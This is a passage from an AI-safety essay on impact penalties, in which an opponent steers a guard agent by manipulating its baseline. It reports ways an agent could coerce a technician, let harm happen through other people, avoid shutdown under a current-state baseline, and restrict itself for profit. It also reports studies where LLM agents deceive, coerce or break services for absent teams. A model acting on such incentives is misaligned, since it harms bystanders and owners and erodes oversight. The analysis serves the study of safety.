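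His example is a robot on a grid with a blue button and a red one. The robot earns r the first time it stands on the blue button. Its penalty is based on attainable utility for a single auxiliary goal, standing on the red button, which is worth p. From n squares away, the robot could collect pγⁿ for this goal, where γ is the discount factor. Moving from n squares away to m squares away therefore incurs a penalty of p|γⁿ − γᵐ|.

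The robot starts seven squares from the red button. The short route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within three squares of the red one, and the long route takes 46 steps and keeps its distance. The robot can also block itself, for free, from moving south for some number of turns k greater than 30. The red button is to the south, so the robot is no longer able to reach it soon, however close it passes. The three plans score as follows:

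- Short route: rγ⁸ − 2p(γ³ − γ⁷)
- Long route: rγ⁴⁶ − 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰)
- Block, then short route: rγ⁸ − p(γ⁷ − γᵏ⁺³)

With r at 2, p at 1, γ at 0.9 and k at 31, the short route scores about 0.36, the long route −0.86, and blocking first 0.41. The robot would sacrifice up to 0.05 of its score to lose the ability to go south, even though it never intended to go there. It would do this to restrict the hypothetical behaviour that the penalty takes into account.

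The size of the effect depends on γ, which Armstrong left open. At γ = 0.99, the robot loses about 0.22 points by blocking and only 0.08 by taking the short route, so it would leave itself free.

The post's title mentions the inaction and initial-state baselines, but its opening sentences introduce an argument about the stepwise baseline. The worked example uses the stepwise baseline, and a short passage at the end extends the argument to the other two. The argument is simpler for those two because the comparison robot stays where it is, seven squares from the red button. If the real robot could ensure that it always needed at least seven turns to reach the button, its penalty for walking past would disappear, whatever the value of γ.

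The argument is an example, not a general theorem, and it relies on a deviation measure based on what the agent could achieve. Guard's penalty counts machines instead. Giving up an ability doesn't change that count, so Guard as specified would incur no penalty for doing so.

A Guard that used attainable utility would be easier to exploit. Rival could leave an unlocked control panel beside Guard's usual route. Walking past would bring many new abilities within reach, and Guard would lose points for each of them. Rival could then offer to lock the panel for a fee slightly smaller than this loss. Guard would accept because it would come out slightly ahead, but its owners would be paying to stop it from using a panel it never meant to touch. Rival could repeat the scheme with another panel the next day.

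One reply is that an agent whose reward depends only on the states it passes through is normally consistent over time. The example is an exception because the block on going south isn't part of the state. Designers could remove the formal inconsistency by adding separate states for "free to go south" and "blocked". The robot would still prefer the blocked state, though, and Rival could still charge for getting it there.

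Another possibility is to have a separate program calculate the penalty as if the agent had never restricted itself. That removes the incentive to trade for a restriction, but an agent that really has given up a dangerous ability also gets no credit for it. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that such trades can be good, since the agent may accept a specialised increase in power in place of a general one. This is a fair point when the agent restricts itself, but it doesn't help when an adversary creates the temptation and then demands something in return for removing it.

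Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give a reason to think the problem extends beyond impact penalties. Economists usually assume a form of discounting that keeps preferences consistent over time, but the definition of rationality does not require it. Miller and Yampolskiy expect that a rational artificial general intelligence will probably lack time-consistent preferences. If so, an adversary could look for similar trades even after designers had repaired the penalty.

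### Moving the reference point

Owners who fear a theft just before launch could measure impact from an earlier date. Suppose their baseline is the warehouse as it stood on 1 January, a month before Rival took the six machines. Retaking the machines restores that state and scores +5, while leaving them with Rival scores −6.

Rival can get around a baseline fixed at 1 January in two ways. It can act before that date, if it can guess it, or it can wait until the owners need to update the baseline. Suppose the owners sell three machines in the spring. The sale counts as a departure from the January baseline, so Guard has a reason to take the machines back from the buyer. The owners will have to move the date forward, and each time they do, anything Rival has taken without their noticing becomes part of the new baseline. They could list and check every change before each update, but an impact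 penalty was supposed to make that unnecessary.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) fixes a different part of the comparison in advance. It proposes charging a toll for an AI agent's side effects, with a contract that specifies which action counts as doing nothing, so the operator can't wait to see the toll and then pick the default that makes its agent look harmless. This sensibly guards against a dishonest operator, but it doesn't stop Rival. The scheme compares the agent's action with doing nothing, starting both from the agent's present history, so machines that Rival has already taken are missing from both sides.

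A commenter on Krakovna's post suggested comparing each outcome with the world as it is now. Stopping the next theft would then leave the machines where they are and score 1.25 − 0.5 = +0.75, while allowing it would score −1. Rival would keep everything it had taken so far but could take no more. Turner replied that he liked this baseline and often came back to it, but that it gives an agent strong reasons to avoid shutdown. The agent is on now and could stay on, so letting someone switch it off counts as a large change.

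Krakovna's post contains two further proposals, neither of which she designed with an adversary in mind. The first is to calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing a forecast of the agent's whole plan with a forecast of doing nothing. In a simple version, designers pick a random number of steps, run both forecasts that far and compare the final states. This requires a complete model of the environment, whereas an inaction rollout requires only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

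Judging the whole plan can help against slices. If Rival intends four single thefts and one closure of the loading bay would prevent them all, the plan scores +0.5 and Guard carries it out. If Guard has to close the bay separately for each theft, and each closure adds to the penalty, the plan scores 5 − 4 − 2 = −1 and Guard does nothing. Adding the slices together also brings back the problem with large raids. If Rival intends to take all ten machines one by one, a permanent closure scores 5 − 10.5 = −5.5. Guard would score highest by closing the bay for four of the thefts and then reopening it for the other six.

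Rival can also wait to form a plan until Guard has made its calculation. If Guard keeps the penalty it already calculated, it can respond freely, but nothing limits the impact of its response. If Guard recalculates, its new forecast of what happens if it does nothing starts from the present and includes whatever Rival has already taken.

Krakovna's second proposal is to restart the initial inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. She suggested it for tasks with infrequent rewards, to stop an agent from undoing its own work after being rewarded for it. The new baseline is what would follow from the last state in which the agent earned a reward if the agent then did nothing. A newsletter summary of the post first described the baseline as that state itself, and Krakovna corrected it.

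If the summary had been right, Guard could have reversed any theft since its last reward without penalty. But under the rule she intended, machines that Rival would have taken anyway are also missing from the baseline, so taking them back counts as impact.

The restart even weakens the protection that the initial inaction baseline offered. Suppose Rival took one machine in the theft that Guard made possible by turning a camera. Recovering it would score Guard 1.75 points more than leaving it, since Guard would earn 1.25 for the recovery, gain 1 for bringing the world one machine closer to the baseline, and lose 0.5 for the disruption. Before Guard can act, Rival stages a raid on four other machines, which doesn't need to succeed. Guard stops the raid and earns its 5 points, and the baseline restarts from a warehouse in which the first machine is already gone. Recovering that machine would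 now move the world away from the baseline, so it scores 1.25 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.25, and Guard leaves it with Rival. Krakovna would add inaction rollouts at each restart to catch delayed effects, but these would only adjust what Guard loses at that moment and would give it no reason to recover the machine later.

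## Evidence from experiments and from markets that pay against a baseline

So far, only arithmetic supports the claim that Rival can steer Guard. No published experiment seems to have let an opponent learn about an agent's impact penalty and adapt to it. In the sushi and vase environments of Krakovna and colleagues, the human and the conveyor belt follow fixed scripts. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, a 2024 paper, gives several agents a joint penalty, but those agents cooperate.

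In SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley found that a simple impact penalty made agents less safe towards newly spawned patterns, because destroying them brought the board closer to its starting configuration. These patterns came from a random spawner, but an opponent who controlled where they appeared could have directed the agent's damage.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Overman and Bayati replace the fixed weight β with one that changes after every step:

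βₜ₊₁ = βₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓ is the loss from the latest action (between 0 and 1), α is the loss rate the designers will tolerate, and η sets how fast the weight β changes. With η and α both at 0.1, a complete failure raises β by 0.09 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01.

They compared this adjustable weight with a fixed one in a gridworld where an agent crosses a board inhabited by eight species, which multiply in summer and thin out in winter. In winter, the agent with the fixed weight once waited 33 steps in a row and visited only 19 cells. The agent with the adjustable weight visited 36 cells but did more harm (55, against 19 for the fixed weight). In summer, it did less harm (61 against 88). When both methods caused harm on 22% to 23% of steps, the agent with the adjustable weight earned a total reward of 70 and the agent with the fixed weight earned 62.

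The method also worked with language models. In one text adventure, an agent with no penalty had a violation rate of 30%. With a target of 10%, the rate was 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward. The games have no "do nothing" action, so the baseline was the available action that broke the fewest ethical rules. In a software test, weaker models reviewed the work of a stronger agent that was sometimes told to misbehave. With a 10% target, bad work got through 9.7% of the time, compared with 55% without the penalty. Four choices of baseline action gave rates between 9.8% and 11.1%.

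Nothing in these tests adapts to the penalty. The species breed according to the season, the games follow their scripts, and the misbehaving agent follows its instructions. The method stayed close to its target when Overman and Bayati raised the frequency of bad instructions from 20% to 80% partway through one run, but they had scheduled that change in advance.

They also prove that the average loss settles at or below α even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets. But the proof assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss, so it doesn't protect against Rival's thefts. If Guard stands idle while Rival empties the warehouse, the rule records no loss at any step. Designers could count the thefts as losses, but then each theft would raise β and make Guard even less likely to intervene.

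Rival could also exploit the rule that adjusts β. Guard blocks a raid on four machines as long as 5 − 4β is positive, which means β must stay below 1.25. Suppose β starts at 1 and Rival arranges three small accidents in a row that the rule counts against Guard. β rises to 1.27, and Guard lets the next raid through. Guard would block raids again after three harmless steps, but Rival needs only one successful raid. Long quiet spells are also risky, because after 34 harmless steps β falls to 0.66, and Guard will run the errand that wipes three machines without any promise from Rival.

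### Favours that harm absent teams

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) put pairs of language-model agents to work in shared code repositories. Each agent owned some files and was supposed to go through a reviewer to request changes to the other's files. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stopped responding. One agent then needed a change that only the file's owner could make, and the owner often made it as a favour.

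In the paper's trap tasks, the obvious change would break a service belonging to a team with no agent present, but a safe alternative always existed. For example, raising a shared limit from 100 to 1,000 would affect every service, whereas adding a separate limit for the service that needed it would affect no others. Across four models, 43.7% of the favours on trap tasks harmed an absent team. The rate was at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and reached 75.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

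Choudhury and colleagues then added a side-effect penalty. Agents already earned 10 points for each test their own work passed, and now both agents also lost 10 points for each failing test that belonged to an absent team. In 200 trap tasks with GPT-6 Luna, the share of favours that did harm fell from 43.9% (68 of 155) without the penalty to 24.1% (34 of 141) with it. Harmless favours rose from 87 to 107, so the agents mostly switched to safer ways of helping.

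It is less clear that the lost points caused the drop, because the agents in the penalty condition also saw a running record of the damage. When other agents received automatic reports of the tests they had broken, without a penalty, the harmful share fell almost as far, to 25.5%. It fell to 20.7% when the reports identified the exact edit responsible. Favours became more common in both cases. For a model that is trying to be helpful, information about the damage may account for most of the reduction in harm.

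This experiment comes closest to showing another agent adapt to a penalty. Some requesters responded by proposing a safer change, which the owner then made. But the requester lost points whenever the owner did, so it had a reason to help keep the penalty down. The absent teams took no actions, and nobody could threaten to break a service if the owner refused a favour.

Such a promise would not have excused the owner anyway, because the penalty counted every failing test, whoever caused it. The repository was reset before each task, so the penalty worked much like a starting-state baseline that counts only losses. A saboteur with access to the files could instead have broken tests to reduce both agents' scores, then demanded favours in return for stopping.

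### Assistants that disempower bystanders

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied harm to a bystander who does act. On a grid five squares wide, a simulated user and a simulated bystander walk towards their own goals while an AI assistant moves boxes to help the user. The researchers measured each person's empowerment, which is how much their choice of moves affects the state of the world three steps later. They say the assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment over the whole run than with an assistant that acts at random.

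They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities, and trained assistants with two different objectives. Among assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps, those that inferred the user's goal and worked towards it disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, while those that tried to increase the user's empowerment did so in 27%. These were the highest and lowest rates for any combination of abilities and objective. The layouts were the same for both objectives, so the difference in rates came from the objective.

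None of these assistants had an impact penalty. Comparing them with a random assistant affects what counts as disempowerment. In one layout, the bystander starts boxed into a corner and the assistant never lets them out. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes free the bystander. With an inaction baseline, leaving the bystander there would count as no impact, because they would be stuck either way.

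The bystander follows a fixed route-planning program, and the paper says that it does not model a strategic response. If designers based a penalty on this measure, a strategic bystander could manipulate it. Someone who always makes the same move in a given situation has no empowerment, because they make no choice that could affect anything. The bystander could therefore vary its moves whenever the assistant stayed idle and follow a rigid routine whenever the assistant acted. Every intervention would then appear to disempower the bystander, even if the assistant had taken nothing away.

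In a preliminary test of a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new training raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly.

### How language-model agents respond to threats

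There is more evidence on whether AI agents give in to one another's threats. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, instructed one language-model agent to influence another by persuasion, deception or coercion. In the test most like a meeting between Guard and Rival, the two agents negotiated a meeting time for their respective users. An agent told to negotiate fairly got its preferred slot in 2.7% of runs. The other instructions gave these results:

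| Instruction | Got its preferred slot | No deal |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Coercion therefore won the slot in over half the runs, but nearly all the others ended with no meeting. If a failed negotiation counts as 0, the coercing agent did better than the fair negotiator in 9 of the 18 pairings of models and worse in 7. Most of the failed negotiations involved Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the other agent turned down. The coercion runs also allowed only 8 turns instead of 12, so some of the failed negotiations may have run out of time.

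Smith and colleagues also tested agents that had to approve or reject another agent's requests. In these tests, deception had the largest effect and coercion the smallest. When a reviewing agent rejected a request after a threat, it mentioned the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that the threat had not affected its decision. No reviewer gave a threat as its reason for approving.

This suggests that Rival would do better to lie about its plans than to threaten openly, because a false forecast of what Rival would do if Guard stayed idle is the kind of deception that worked best. But these reviewers could set a threat aside and judge the request on its merits, which Guard can't do if it follows its formula.

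Designers can change how a model responds to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tested, on 101 scenarios, four methods of making an agent treat a threat to burn money exactly as it would a threat to hurt its owner. Telling the model to do this worked poorly. Fine-tuning and a three-step procedure both worked much better. In the three-step procedure, the model detects the substitute threat, translates it into the ordinary kind, and then responds to the translation without seeing the original. This procedure had the fewest side effects on other behaviour.

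A model's results in one test may not predict its results in another. In Payne's nuclear simulations, Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none of the games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. A model that handles Rival well when it has plenty of time could do badly when a raid is minutes away.

Researchers are also giving agents ways to bind themselves. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language models negotiate contracts, some in ordinary language, before they move or trade, and another model acts as judge. The contracts are meant for cooperation, but Rival could use the same arrangement to make a threat binding. A judge that understands ordinary language might also be able to decide whether Guard had blocked a raid, which is hard for a simple program on a blockchain.

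### Factories that made more waste gas

Outside the laboratory, people have inflated baselines for money. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a factory in a developing country could earn carbon credits by emitting less than it otherwise would have. Some of the most profitable projects were at plants that made the refrigerant HCFC-22 and produced HFC-23 as a waste gas. The mechanism treated a tonne of HFC-23 as equivalent to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits, worth €117,000 at €10 a credit.

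Michael Wara (2007) estimated in *Is the global carbon market working?* that buyers would pay €4.7 billion for the credits, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. A plant could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant.

The baseline was the gas the plant would have released without the project. A plant could therefore earn more credits by generating more waste gas to destroy, either by making more refrigerant or by running the process less efficiently. To prevent this, the rules limited credits to plants with an operating history and capped the waste gas that could earn credits at 3% of refrigerant output, but a plant that could run more cleanly still had a reason to stay near the cap. In 2011 the mechanism's board lowered the cap to 1%, and the European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its own carbon market from 2013.

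The clearest evidence comes from Russia, which took part in a related scheme called Joint Implementation. In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) examined all the Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, another industrial gas. Every project increased its waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn more credits by producing more.

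### Paper mills that turned down their own generators

In demand response programs, electricity markets pay large customers to use less power when supplies are tight. The payment depends on how far the customer's use falls below a baseline estimated from its earlier use. If a mill normally draws 10 megawatts from the grid but draws 30 while the operator is measuring its baseline, it can go back to 10 and be paid for a reduction of 20.

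According to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), several participants in a New England programme inflated their baselines in 2007. Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine with its own generators, ran them at lower output during the measurement period and bought more power from the grid. It then returned to its usual pattern and received payments for reductions it had not made. In a 2013 settlement, Rumford agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return about $2.8 million. FERC also imposed penalties of $5 million on a second mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, and $7.5 million on a consultancy, Competitive Energy Services. Both contested the findings.

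The inflated baselines lasted because the operator didn't update them on days when it accepted a customer's offer to reduce its use. A customer that offered at the lowest permitted price nearly every day could keep its baseline from changing. In 2008 the operator changed the minimum price so that it would accept such offers less often and baselines would catch up with actual use.

### How far the markets resemble Guard

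In both markets, payments depended on the difference between what happened and the baseline, which is what would otherwise have happened, and someone with an interest in the result could change the baseline. A plant that produces extra gas in order to destroy it enlarges the baseline harm, as Rival does when it plans a bigger raid. The Russian projects suggest that such manipulation can become routine when it pays well and the rules allow it.

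But the plants and mills manipulated their own baselines and collected the money themselves. Rival gets nothing directly from Guard's formula and gains only from what Guard then does or doesn't do, so it has to predict Guard's response correctly and have some use for it. The market cases are therefore closer to an agent gaming its own penalty, and we can't infer from them how often an outsider would make this effort for an indirect reward.

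Rival may also face fewer obstacles than the plants and mills did. The plants had to make the gas and the mills had to buy the power, which left records that a regulator could check against earlier years. Rival may need only a promise about a world that never comes about, where nobody can take measurements. FERC could also fine the mills several times what they had gained, whereas Guard's designers may have no power over Rival. The cap on creditable waste is the easiest market remedy for them to copy, because it limits what the baseline can contain without requiring anyone to prove the other side's intent.

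## Baselines that hold the other agent's behaviour fixed

A cap limits how much harm the baseline can contain. Designers could instead take Rival's choice of response out of the comparison. Its promises work because it behaves one way if Guard acts and another way if Guard stays idle, and the penalty counts the difference. To remove that difference, Guard can forecast the no-op world with Rival behaving as it does when it sees Guard act. The score for an action a becomes

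U(a) = r(a, σ(a)) − β · d(w(a, σ(a)); w(no-op, σ(a)))

The only change is at the end, where σ(a) replaces σ(no-op). Rival's plans for an idle Guard no longer affect the penalty.

### Turner's three cases

Turner developed this kind of baseline in 2018 while trying to prevent interference, such as stopping a human from eating the sushi, which he called clinginess. He models a game between a machine M and a human H, who can represent everybody else. Their policies are π_M and π_H, and ∅ means doing nothing. effects(π_H, π_M) is the set of everything that happens, immediately or later, if they follow those policies.

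In the one-off case, each player moves once. M can press a button that razes a city for 0.001 points of utility, or leave it alone. H has no chance to react, so M is responsible for whatever happens only if it acts:

effects(π_H, π_M) − effects(π_H, ∅)

This is the ordinary inaction baseline, and Turner thought it correct here.

In the stationary repeated case, the players move many times and see each other's moves, but no move changes what anyone can do later. H may now change its mind because of something M did. Turner wrote π_H|π_M for what H would do on seeing M carry out its policy, and put that behaviour into the no-op world as well:

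effects(π_H|π_M, π_M) − effects(π_H|π_M, ∅)

If M's move annoys H and H kicks over a bin, the bin falls in both worlds and M loses nothing for it.

In the general repeated case, earlier moves change later options, and the formula fails. Suppose H can break a vase only after M has pushed it to the left. M pushes it and H breaks it. In the no-op world, H takes the same actions but the vase is out of reach and survives, so M loses points for H's decision.

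Turner's repair was to compare one turn at a time. At each turn, M makes a forecast in which it follows its plan up to and including that turn and then stops, and another in which it stops one turn sooner. Anything that appears only in the longer version is due to that turn's action. By the time H breaks the vase, the vase has already moved in both forecasts, so M isn't responsible. (This works only if the forecast M makes when it pushes the vase leaves out what H will later decide. Otherwise the breakage shows up there.)

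Turner then added the exact-match rule to correct one more problem. If M plans to push a vase off a table and catch it, stopping after the push would break the vase, so M would lose points for damage that never happens. The rule therefore counts only effects that also occur at the same moment under the full plan. The number of forecasts grows with the number of turns but not with the number of people H stands for.

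All this assumes that M can identify every relevant agent, predict each one perfectly, and reason sensibly about what each would do in situations that never arise.

### What happens to Rival's promises

In the example of the errand that wipes three machines for 2 points, Rival has promised to wipe the same three if Guard stays idle and to do nothing if Guard runs the errand. In the new baseline, therefore, Guard is idle, Rival does nothing, and all ten machines are intact. The errand scores 2 − 3 = −1, so Guard leaves the machines alone however precise Rival's promise is.

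The promise to repaint three machines after a block also fails. Rival repaints them in both worlds, so the repainting adds nothing to the penalty. Rival also goes home in both worlds, so the four machines it came for stay where they are and add nothing either, and blocking scores the full 5.

A raid on eight machines gives the same result if Rival gives up when it sees the block. But Rival can prevent itself from giving up, for example by sending a driverless lorry programmed to keep ramming the door until it has loaded eight machines. Like the asteroid, the lorry does the same thing whatever Guard does, so holding its behaviour fixed changes nothing. If Guard is idle, the lorry leaves with eight machines, so blocking it scores −3 again.

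| What Guard does | Ordinary inaction baseline | Rival's behaviour held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a raid on four machines | 5 − 4 = +1 | 5 − 0 = +5 |
| Blocks the same raid, and Rival repaints three others | 5 − 7 = −2 | 5 − 0 = +5 |
| Blocks a raid on eight, and Rival gives up | 5 − 8 = −3 | 5 − 0 = +5 |
| Blocks a raid on eight by the lorry | 5 − 8 = −3 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| Wipes three machines that Rival would otherwise wipe | 2 − 0 = +2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

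The rule also removes Guard's clinginess towards its owners. When they responded to a blocked raid by moving three machines to a safer building, the ordinary baseline gave Guard a reason to lock them out first. Under this rule, the move appears in both the baseline and the actual world, so locking the door would lose Guard half a point and gain it nothing.

Guard's forecasts also become easier to check, because the penalty depends on how Rival reacts to what Guard does, and Guard can observe that reaction afterwards. A bluff about repainting machines no longer deters Guard, so Guard blocks and exposes the bluff.

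Holding Rival's behaviour fixed doesn't solve the problem of faits accomplis, because machines that Rival took before switch-on are still missing from the baseline. The rule even makes one case worse, the theft of six machines that Guard made possible by turning a camera. Under the initial inaction baseline, retaking them scored +5, because Rival would never have come if the camera had stayed on the door. With its behaviour held fixed, Rival still takes them in the baseline, since a camera doesn't physically stop anyone, and retaking them scores 5 − 6 = −1.

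### Reactions that come from a machine

Rival can exploit the assumption that Guard knows who the agents are. Suppose Rival hides a paint sprayer in the warehouse and wires it to the shutter that Guard closes to block a raid. Closing the shutter then sprays paint over the six machines Rival isn't trying to take. Nobody decides anything after the shutter closes, so the paint looks like an ordinary consequence of Guard's action. Blocking scores 5 − 6 = −1, so Guard stays idle.

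Krakovna suggested holding fixed everything in the environment that reacts to the agent, not only people. That would deal with the sprayer, but a vase pushed off a table also reacts, by breaking. If designers hold that reaction fixed, the vase breaks in both worlds and the penalty disappears. They therefore have to decide which events count as reactions and which as consequences, and Rival can choose its equipment once it knows what they decided.

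### Harm that Guard can now cause through others

Suppose Guard can run a noisy errand that is harmless in itself and worth 2 points. Guard knows that the noise will bring in a neighbour who smashes three machines. Under the ordinary baseline, the errand scores 2 − 3 = −1. If the baseline holds the neighbour's behaviour fixed, he smashes the machines in both worlds, so the penalty is 0 and Guard runs the errand for a score of +2.

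Guard can also recruit people on purpose. Turner described two ways to do so. If M and H can affect each other only through their actions and what they observe, M can threaten H with something terrible unless H carries out M's plan. If M can also interfere with H directly, it can use cruder methods. Suppose Guard earns its 2 points if the three machines are wiped, no matter who wipes them. It tells a technician that it will cut the building's power unless she wipes them, and she gives in. The baseline holds her behaviour fixed, so she wipes them there too, even without the threat, and Guard scores +2. Because she gives in, Guard never has to cut the power, so the threat adds no penalty. Rival had the same advantage in the earlier examples.

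The rule also goes wrong when a threat against Guard is sincere. Suppose Rival really will smash the other six machines if Guard blocks a raid on four. The six machines are smashed in the baseline too, so their loss adds no penalty. Guard blocks the raid for +5, and its owners lose six machines to save four. If Rival held hostages instead, Guard would storm the building, because the hostages also die in its baseline. Designers could add the hostages' lives to the task reward, but only if they foresaw the danger.

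### Controlling everyone or trusting everyone

Turner concluded that impact measures lie on a continuum. At one end, the agent is held responsible for everything that follows from its actions, including other people's choices, which gives it a reason to take away their freedom to choose. At the other end, it is held responsible only for what it does itself, and the designers in effect assume that nobody else can be corrupted. He thought that under his own rule an agent with good goals would stay safe, while one with bad goals would stay roughly as dangerous as before. That is a serious defect, since bad goals were the reason for limiting impact.

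A rule between the two ends would have to distinguish an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from an agent that does something ordinary, after which someone decides to break a vase. Turner didn't see how to do this without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. A special penalty for killing H wouldn't be enough, because the agent could still use other forms of coercion.

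Krakovna wondered whether some combination of the two baselines could avoid the trade-off. A simple one is to calculate both penalties and subtract the larger. Wiping three machines that Rival would otherwise wipe then scores −1, and so does the errand that enrages the neighbour. But when Rival promises to repaint three machines after a block, the larger penalty is 7 and Guard stays idle. Subtracting the smaller penalty gets Guard to block but also permits both harmful errands. The larger penalty leaves the warehouse badly defended, but it seems the better choice for a powerful AI, whose designers have more to fear from what it does than from what it fails to prevent.

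Turner suspected that a better rule, if one exists, might use something equivalent to the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among several players. Each player's share is the amount it adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the players could join. When either Guard or Rival would wipe the three machines, Guard adds 3 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its share is 1.5. When the damage needs both Guard's noise and the neighbour's temper, Guard adds 0 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its share is again 1.5. The Shapley value is more even-handed than either baseline, but with β at 1 both errands still score +0.5. Guard would refuse them only if β were above 4/3.

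Turner later decided that the trouble came from counting effects on the world at all, and moved on to attainable utility.

### Removing a path from a causal diagram

Causal influence diagrams give researchers a more general way to express this kind of comparison. They show an agent's decisions, its rewards and the relevant facts about the world as points, with arrows running from causes to effects. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which would change attendance and therefore the students' test results. With the diagram, the lecturer can ask what the results would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. Turner's no-op world has the same form, because Guard stays idle while Rival does what it would have done had Guard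 acted.

They also define a response incentive, which a fact about the world has if every optimal policy would change its decision after some change in that fact. Designers can use the diagram to rule out a response incentive by checking three necessary conditions. The fact must influence something the agent observes, the observation must carry information about the reward that the agent's other observations lack, and the decision must affect the reward. With the ordinary baseline, what Rival plans to do if Guard is idle affects the penalty, so Guard may have to respond to that plan. Holding Rival's behaviour fixed removes the arrow from the plan to the penalty. Another arrow remains, because Guard still earns a reward for blocking only if Rival would otherwise have taken machines.

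Hiding Rival's announcements from Guard may not work, because Guard could infer Rival's plans from other evidence, such as a delivery of paint. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a system that predicts students' grades can respond to race without being told it, because race influences which high school they attended. The remedy there is to withhold the school from the system. Designers could likewise hide everything that might reveal Rival's plans, but this would also hide genuine warnings.

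Carey adds the concept of an impact incentive, which exists when every optimal policy would, in some circumstances, move a variable more than a set distance from its value under a baseline policy. This can happen whenever the agent's decision affects both the variable and the reward, even if the variable does not affect the reward. Penalising the change makes the variable affect the reward, which, as Carey points out, gives the agent a reason to control the variable to keep it near its baseline value. Turner's clingy agent does this with other people's behaviour.

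In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) consider things that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent calculates its reward as if these had the values they would have had under a default action, so it gains nothing by changing them.

If designers treat the technician's behaviour this way, Guard no longer gains by threatening her. Without a threat she wouldn't have wiped the machines, so Guard calculates a reward of 0. The errand that enrages the neighbour still scores +2, because Guard carries out the errand itself and the smashed machines are only a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. Their method requires the protected variable to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which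 opens under the right pressure but survives fumbling. An angry neighbour may not be that stable, and Rival certainly isn't, because it reacts on purpose. The method would also give Guard no reward for deterrence. Switching on a floodlight saves machines only by changing Rival's mind, and the calculation leaves out that change.

### What these methods need to know about Rival

The path-specific method replaces Rival's behaviour with what Rival would have done had Guard taken the default action. If the default is the no-op, Guard again needs a forecast of σ(no-op), which Rival can lie about. Guard can't rely on trials instead because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, experiments cannot identify path-specific effects beyond a single time step. For example, a trial can show a technician who has received a threat or one who hasn't, but not one who has received it and behaves as if she hadn't.

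Carey suggests avoiding a similar difficulty with impact penalties by comparing how often each outcome occurs under the agent's policy and under the baseline policy. Designers could measure both frequencies by experiment. But Rival would be present during the trials in which Guard is idle, and could behave differently in them, as the paper mills did while the grid operator was measuring their usual demand.

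The forecast also depends on when Rival learns that Guard is idle. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes changes that happen before the players choose their policies from changes that happen afterwards, when they can no longer adapt. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) uses a hiring game in which a firm can see a worker's education but not whether the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. Suppose half of all workers are hard-working, the firm hires only graduates, and something stops the worker from attending university. If the firm has already fixed its policy, it rejects the worker and loses 0.5 on average. If it knew beforehand that the worker couldn't attend, it would hire the worker and gain 0.5 on average.

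To forecast Rival's behaviour, Guard has to know Rival's goals if Rival can adapt, but only its policy if it can't. Even a fixed policy isn't enough for Turner's baseline, because it may already include the instruction to wipe three machines if Guard is idle. Designers also have to cut the arrow from Guard's action to Rival's decision. Mishra and colleagues provide a set of basic operations that can express such a cut. They also allow some agents to know about a change while others don't, whereas earlier work assumed that either all or none know. Designers could therefore let the owners respond to an idle Guard while holding Rival's behaviour fixed, provided that Guard can tell the owners from Rival.

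*Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) measures the part of an action's effect that passes through chosen agents, and gives an algorithm for estimating it. Guard could use such an estimate to separate the machines Rival repaints from those Guard's own block affects. The paper leaves to future work cases where hidden factors influence both the actions and the outcome, and an opponent that conceals its reasons is likely to introduce such factors. Predicting Rival's behaviour accurately may also not be enough, because Guard would have to know what causes it. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that predict the same outcomes for every policy, yet only one of each pair identifies the agent's incentives correctly.

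### Planning in a deliberately altered world

Koen Holtman, who had asked for impact models with at least two players, later proposed a method that changes the whole world in which the agent plans. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021), the agent learns a model of the real world and uses it to build a second model that is wrong on purpose. The agent finds the best action in the second model and performs it in the real world. Holtman applies this method to an emergency stop button, and to a terminal through which people can correct the agent's reward function without giving the agent a reason to manipulate them.

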